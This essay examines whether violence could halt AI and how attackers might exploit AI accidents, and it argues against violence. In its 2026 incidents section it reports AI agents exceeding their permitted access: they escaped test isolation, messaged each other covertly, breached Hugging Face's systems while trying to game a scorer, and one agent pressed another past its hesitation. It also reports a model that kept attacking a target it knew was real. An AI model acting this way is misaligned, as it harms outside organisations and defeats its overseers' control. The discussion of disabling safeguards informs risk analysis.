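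### Whether violence could stop AI

Abrahms found in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) that terrorist groups rarely win the concessions they demand. The 28 groups he examined achieved 7 percent of their combined 42 policy aims. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most against governments or occupying armies. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Movements that choose violence may already face tougher opponents, so their methods may not explain the whole gap.

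These studies concern territory and governments. Attacks on technology have a more mixed record, and some have worked. In 1830, farm labourers in southern England smashed hundreds of threshing machines. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines never returned on the same scale. But farmers had cheap labour and lost little by giving up the machines, whereas AI companies expect enormous profits from AI.

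Animal-rights extremists also had some success. In 2004 Cambridge University abandoned a planned primate laboratory, partly because of the cost of protecting it. The same year, builders stopped work on an animal laboratory at Oxford after threats. Construction resumed about sixteen months later, and the laboratory opened in 2008.

Attacks on AI have delayed development by much less than that. The costliest sabotage Lubrano describes stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for several days in 2024 and cost the company several hundred million euros by its own count. The Mesa explosion caused about $150,000 of damage. Dawn's *US prosecutors say OpenAI firebomber was trying to kill boss Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single funding round, roughly a million times as much.

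Even a successful attack on one developer would leave the others. If saboteurs stopped the leading company for a year and its closest competitor was four months behind, the most advanced AI would arrive about four months late. Saboteurs would have to stop every developer to stop AI altogether. If there were ten developers and an independent 50 percent chance of permanently stopping each, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 0.1 percent. Several developers are in China, and an American attacker using firebombs could do little to stop them.

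Intimidation works better on individuals than on projects. Scripps News reports that the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in tears and cited threats over a new data centre, but the data centre was still being built.

Many attackers don't expect to stop AI themselves. Lubrano separates attacks on infrastructure, which are meant to hasten a general collapse, from attacks on people, which are meant to inspire imitators. The document Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote fits the second type, because its author wrote that he had to "lead by example". Kaczynski's case shows that this can partly succeed, because he gained readers even though computing didn't slow down. In April 2026, thirty years after Kaczynski's arrest, Italian police detained a 26-year-old man in Rome on suspicion of planning attacks inspired by him. The man ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers.

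### The cost to peaceful critics

Violence also causes problems for people who oppose AI lawfully. After the San Francisco attack, the campaign group PauseAI had to explain that the suspect had no role in the group, though he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted roughly 34 messages. Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) reports that none of them contained an explicit call to violence. The Future of Life Institute, which also warns about the dangers of AI, condemned the attack the same day.

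Whether such episodes reduce public support for a movement is less clear. In experiments published in 2020, the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found that extreme protest reduced support for the movement behind it. But in 2022 he and colleagues found that when one faction used radical tactics, a moderate faction in the same movement looked more reasonable and gained support. Neither set of experiments tested reactions to the attempted murder of a company's founder, which most people would presumably judge much more harshly than a disruptive protest.

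Attacks may also drive projects into secrecy. The best-studied example is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, though a state carried it out. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapon without a firm decision, and that the bombing led Saddam Hussein to start a secret programme with far more people and money. An AI laboratory that hid its work from saboteurs would also hide it from inspectors and journalists. Secrecy can also provoke further threats. The Michigan township with a moratorium had no data centre planned, but it received a great deal of abuse after its officials refused to say whether they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

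These drawbacks should dissuade anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe from using violence. Suppose lawful regulation has a 20 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe, and a campaign of violence has a 1 percent chance of stopping AI by itself. If the violence lowers regulation's chance of success by one percentage point, to 19 percent, the combined chance falls to 19.8 percent, and the catastrophe becomes slightly more likely. In this example, violence would help only if it lowered regulation's chance of success by less than about 0.8 percentage points.

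That argument won't persuade an anti-technology actor who thinks regulated AI is no better than any other kind. Using the values given for him earlier, he would attack once he was convinced that somebody was about to launch, provided his chance of success was above about 4 percent. The argument also won't persuade somebody who mainly wants revenge, because he doesn't need AI development to stop.

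## Whether such actors could exploit AI accidents

An omnicidal actor who can't build a dangerous AI might still obstruct the people trying to contain somebody else's accident. He would have to hear about the accident in time and have access to something the containment effort depended on.

Kallenborn and Ackerman count this kind of sabotage among three ways in which terrorists could bring about human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation:

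- In an *existential attack*, terrorists set out to cause the catastrophe. The attack is direct if they use a weapon of their own, and indirect if they trick or provoke a state into using its weapons.
- In a *spoiler attack*, they sabotage a measure that would have prevented a catastrophe from some other source.
- *Systemic harm* is a side effect of terrorism with smaller aims. An attack changes what governments do, and the change leaves humanity more exposed to some other danger.

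Kallenborn and Ackerman compare these pathways by how much the attackers must want a global catastrophe, how capable they must be, and how far success depends on circumstances they don't control. The table summarizes their discussion. The "low" for direct attacks is an inference from their view that capability is the main obstacle to such attacks.

| Pathway | Must the attackers want a global catastrophe? | Capability needed | Dependence on circumstances |
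|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Yes | Extremely high | Low, once they have the weapon |
| Indirect attack | Yes | High | High, because leaders must react as planned during a tense crisis |
| Spoiler attack | Often, but not always | Often modest | Very high, because a catastrophe must already be approaching |
| Systemic harm | No | Anything from low to high | Higher for cruder attacks |

In the last row, capability and luck can partly replace each other. A crude assassination might start a war between great powers, but only if they were already close to fighting. A group that detonated a nuclear weapon would depend less on luck, but few groups could get one.

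### An AI launched without safeguards

A direct attack with AI would mean launching a superintelligence and either ordering it to kill everyone or not caring what it did. Better safety research and safety standards would not necessarily prevent this, because a terrorist could ignore them.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think the danger depends on what it takes to build such a system. Few terrorists will manage it if it takes a huge data centre and rare skills, but many more could if a laptop with an internet connection is enough. Even if a data centre is needed, a radicalised computer scientist who already worked at one might be able to do it.

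In 2023, they put the immediate risk at zero because no superintelligence existed. In Stone's interview *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (2023), Ackerman said an AI able to destroy humanity on its own might be five or fifty years away, or might never come.

### Sabotage at the right moment

Ackerman was more worried about spoiler attacks. He told Stone that they were much more plausible than attacks that cause extinction directly, and gave the example of terrorists removing the safeguards that stop an existing AI from going rogue.

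Kallenborn and Ackerman's main illustration is an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. In *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a short version of their argument published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the leader of a spiritual group decides that a higher power has sent the asteroid. He damages the launch pad of the rocket meant to deflect it, which he can do without knowing how to move an asteroid or even build a rocket. Repairs would take at least three weeks, and the asteroid is due the next day.

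Saboteurs need not want a catastrophe either. A nationalist group that hated a peace deal might wreck talks between two nuclear powers without wanting a nuclear war. An employee of an AI company might switch off the monitoring of a dangerous system because he thought the AI deserved freedom. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, removing an AI's safeguards would take more technical understanding than disrupting talks, but many terrorist organisations, and even some people acting alone, might have that understanding.

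Hostile actors would find it difficult to time their attacks. If terrorists disrupt a climate summit, governments can hold another a few weeks later, and sabotaging an asteroid mission when no asteroid is coming only wastes some money. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention an asteroid discovered in 2022 that is big enough to destroy humanity, but astronomers do not expect it to cross the Earth's orbit for centuries.

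Suppose an AI safeguard will be needed to prevent a catastrophe during only one week in the next ten years. With no backup, a saboteur who disables it for one week chosen at random has about a 0.2 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. A backup that works nine times out of ten would cut that chance to 0.02 percent.

But if nobody notices the damage for a year, his chance is 10 percent without a backup and 1 percent with one. Hidden sabotage is therefore far more dangerous than a visible explosion, and checking often that a safeguard still works may be as valuable as guarding it. Kallenborn and Ackerman also recommend backups, and extra security when a safeguard matters most.

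The comparison with asteroids may also make spoiler attacks on AI seem less likely than they are. People can't make asteroids arrive sooner, but companies keep building and testing more capable AI systems, so situations where a safeguard matters could arise much more often.

### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran these tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public, as it explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet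 and began to work together.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

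After OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment had left the connection open. The models mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise. One older model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest model stopped.

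These were AI accidents, because neither company intended the harm. Nobody died, and the agents were trying to pass tests rather than take over the world. But their unintended behaviour reached the computers of organisations uninvolved in the tests. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models, including ones that anybody can download, to have similar abilities soon. Accidents would then no longer be limited to a few large companies that can afford to investigate them.

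### Whether anyone took advantage

OpenAI and METR name no hostile group in their main accounts of the July break-in, and Anthropic names none in its disclosure. This is only weak evidence that nobody took advantage. The investigators were studying what the AI systems had done, and an outsider who exploited the incidents might not have shown up in their data. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had not even noticed Claude's intrusions.

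Still, a terrorist group waiting for news of an AI accident to exploit would have missed these, because hardly anyone knew about them at the time. The main attack on Hugging Face took place on 11 and 12 July, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company didn't find it until 24 July.

An employee would have been much better placed. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July the company opened an inquiry into a related security problem, but the leaders running it did not realise that agents were communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

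Even without a saboteur inside the company, the warning got lost on its way to the people who needed it, which is about all a saboteur could have hoped for. This suggests that ordinary confusion is a bigger problem than sabotage for now. It also means that a company might mistake real sabotage for more confusion.

AI accidents can create opportunities for people who had no part in them. Some of OpenAI's agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a harmful program that was available on a public software site for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

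The agents might also be open to manipulation. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated because it recognised that it shouldn't harm an outside company's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. A hostile person posing as one of them might have been able to give them worse goals, though nobody is reported to have tried.

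### Who would gain from an accident

An omnicidal actor has a reason to sabotage efforts to contain any accident that could lead to human extinction. So does someone who is losing to a rival and prefers extinction to defeat, unless the accident sets the rival back enough to prevent that defeat.

A control-seeking actor wants an accident that frightens people without killing him or wrecking the country. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite the Reichstag fire of 1933, which the Nazis used to justify suspending civil liberties. After an AI accident, a ruler could seize the country's AI companies in the name of safety and would then own the technology he needs to stay in power.

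But he can't easily choose how large an accident will be, so causing one himself would be riskier than waiting until someone else's is over and exaggerating it. The outcome could be similar if a well-meaning government introduced constant surveillance after a real attack and a later ruler abused it. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that some scholars count permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe. On that view, even a small attack could lead to one if governments reacted badly enough.

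A retributive actor gains little from an accident that kills everyone, but he might gain a lot from a smaller one that distracts a careful developer's staff while he steals its AI. OpenAI seems to have considered its model's safety, because it quarantined the weights of the model that had driven the attack.

An anti-technology actor would exploit an AI accident mostly by telling recruits that it proved him right. He has no wish to make an AI harder to switch off. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* argues that anger about AI will probably spread beyond the three movements that Lubrano studied. It points to an "accountability gap" when AI contributes to harm. If an AI ruins someone's life and no person or company has to answer for it, the victim may be easier to recruit.

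### Governments that react too fast

Terrorists could make an AI accident more likely without thinking about AI. In one of Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples of systemic harm, a government sends a superintelligence to hunt down a terrorist group and hastily removes the limits on what it can do, and the AI becomes a greater danger than the terrorists were.

The decision model from earlier shows why a fairly cautious government might do this. The secure dictator would launch only if his chance of control was above 75 percent. Suppose a wave of bombings makes him fear for his rule, and the value he places on holding back falls from 50 to −20. With his other values unchanged, he would launch at any chance above 40 percent. He would now take a much larger risk with an AI that is no safer than before.

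If the bombers wanted that reaction, the event would be an indirect attack rather than systemic harm, because they would be using the government's AI as their weapon. An observer might not be able to tell which it was, but the difference would hardly change the government's best response, which is to keep the safeguards on.

Terrorism can also do systemic harm by stopping useful work or diverting attention from it. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine terrorists killing many people with an engineered disease, after which frightened governments restrict biological research so tightly that scientists can't respond to a worse, natural pandemic. Something similar could happen with AI if an attack led governments to restrict access to advanced models, shutting out independent researchers who look for faults in them. A government might also move its best computer security staff to counterterrorism,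 leaving fewer people to watch the AI companies.

In their article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Kallenborn and Ackerman compare this to an autoimmune reaction, in which the body's defences do the damage. Extinction would follow only if some other danger arose while governments were distracted. Once things calmed down, governments could turn back to that danger.

### Wars between other people

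Aum Shinrikyo hoped to set off a war between great powers and survive it. When a third party provokes a nuclear war between two nuclear states, strategists call it a catalytic nuclear war. During the Cold War, the main worry was that a small nuclear power might deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a war.

In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson acknowledges that many people considered catalytic nuclear war unworkable. He thinks digital technology has made it more plausible, because a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to start one and may be able to do so with false information. In his summary for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, he describes a false news report from 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's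 defence minister believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

AI makes convincing fake recordings and pictures cheaper to produce, and it may also be part of the systems that warn a government of an attack. Suppose an army uses AI to search satellite images and social media for signs that a neighbour is preparing to strike. During a border crisis, somebody floods the internet with fake evidence that the neighbour's missile launchers are moving, and the AI reports that an attack is likely. The officers on duty have only minutes to decide, and the system is usually right, so they put their own missiles on alert. The neighbour sees a real alert and now has reason to fear an attack. The AI's mistake is an accident from the two states' point of view, but the person who planted the evidence has misused the system to cause it.

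Johnson uses the term "automation bias" for the officers' excessive trust in the machine. This bias can also make them miss a real attack because the AI has dismissed it. Modern command systems collect so much data that people struggle to check where it came from. Some of these systems handle both conventional and nuclear weapons, so an attempt to interfere with one kind of weapon can look like an attack on the other.

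Other experts expect AI to make nuclear weapons safer by reducing information overload and giving commanders a clearer picture. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also raises the possibility that commanders might trust the machine too little. The Arms Control Association published a review of Johnson's book that describes keeping AI out of nuclear command as emerging conventional wisdom. But a rule that only a human may order a launch would not solve the problem, because the human might rely on an AI's report when deciding.

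### When people don't react as planned

Kallenborn and Ackerman consider this kind of plot unreliable because it works only if other people make the mistakes the plotter wants, and only when two nuclear states are already close to war.

Past scares partly support them. In 1983, as *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) recounts, a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. In 2016 the Pakistani minister answered the fake report with a tweet, and Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious.

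The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* reports a more recent case. In the hours after India struck Pakistan on 10 May 2025, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. The Center thinks these fakes could easily have prolonged the conflict, but India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

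Three escapes are not many, and a determined plotter might plant several kinds of false evidence at once. But that would also give the two governments more to check. Johnson accepts that they might discover the deception or reassure each other through private channels. They would have good reason to try because, as Ackerman told Stone, none of America's rivals wants the world destroyed.

The objection is weaker if everyone relies on the same machine. Suppose a plot needs five officials to believe a false warning, and each has a 60 percent chance of believing it. If they judge independently, the chance that all five believe it is about 8 percent. If they all accept one AI system's assessment, and the fake evidence has a 60 percent chance of fooling that system, the chance that all five believe it is 60 percent. Petrov mattered because he judged the warning himself instead of relying on the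 computer.

An AI accident may also make people more careful, which is the opposite of what a hostile actor wants. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI delayed the training of its most advanced models and tightened its security. A government that feared losing a race or a war might not be so careful. But an omnicidal actor who caused a small accident today could easily make the large one he wants less likely.
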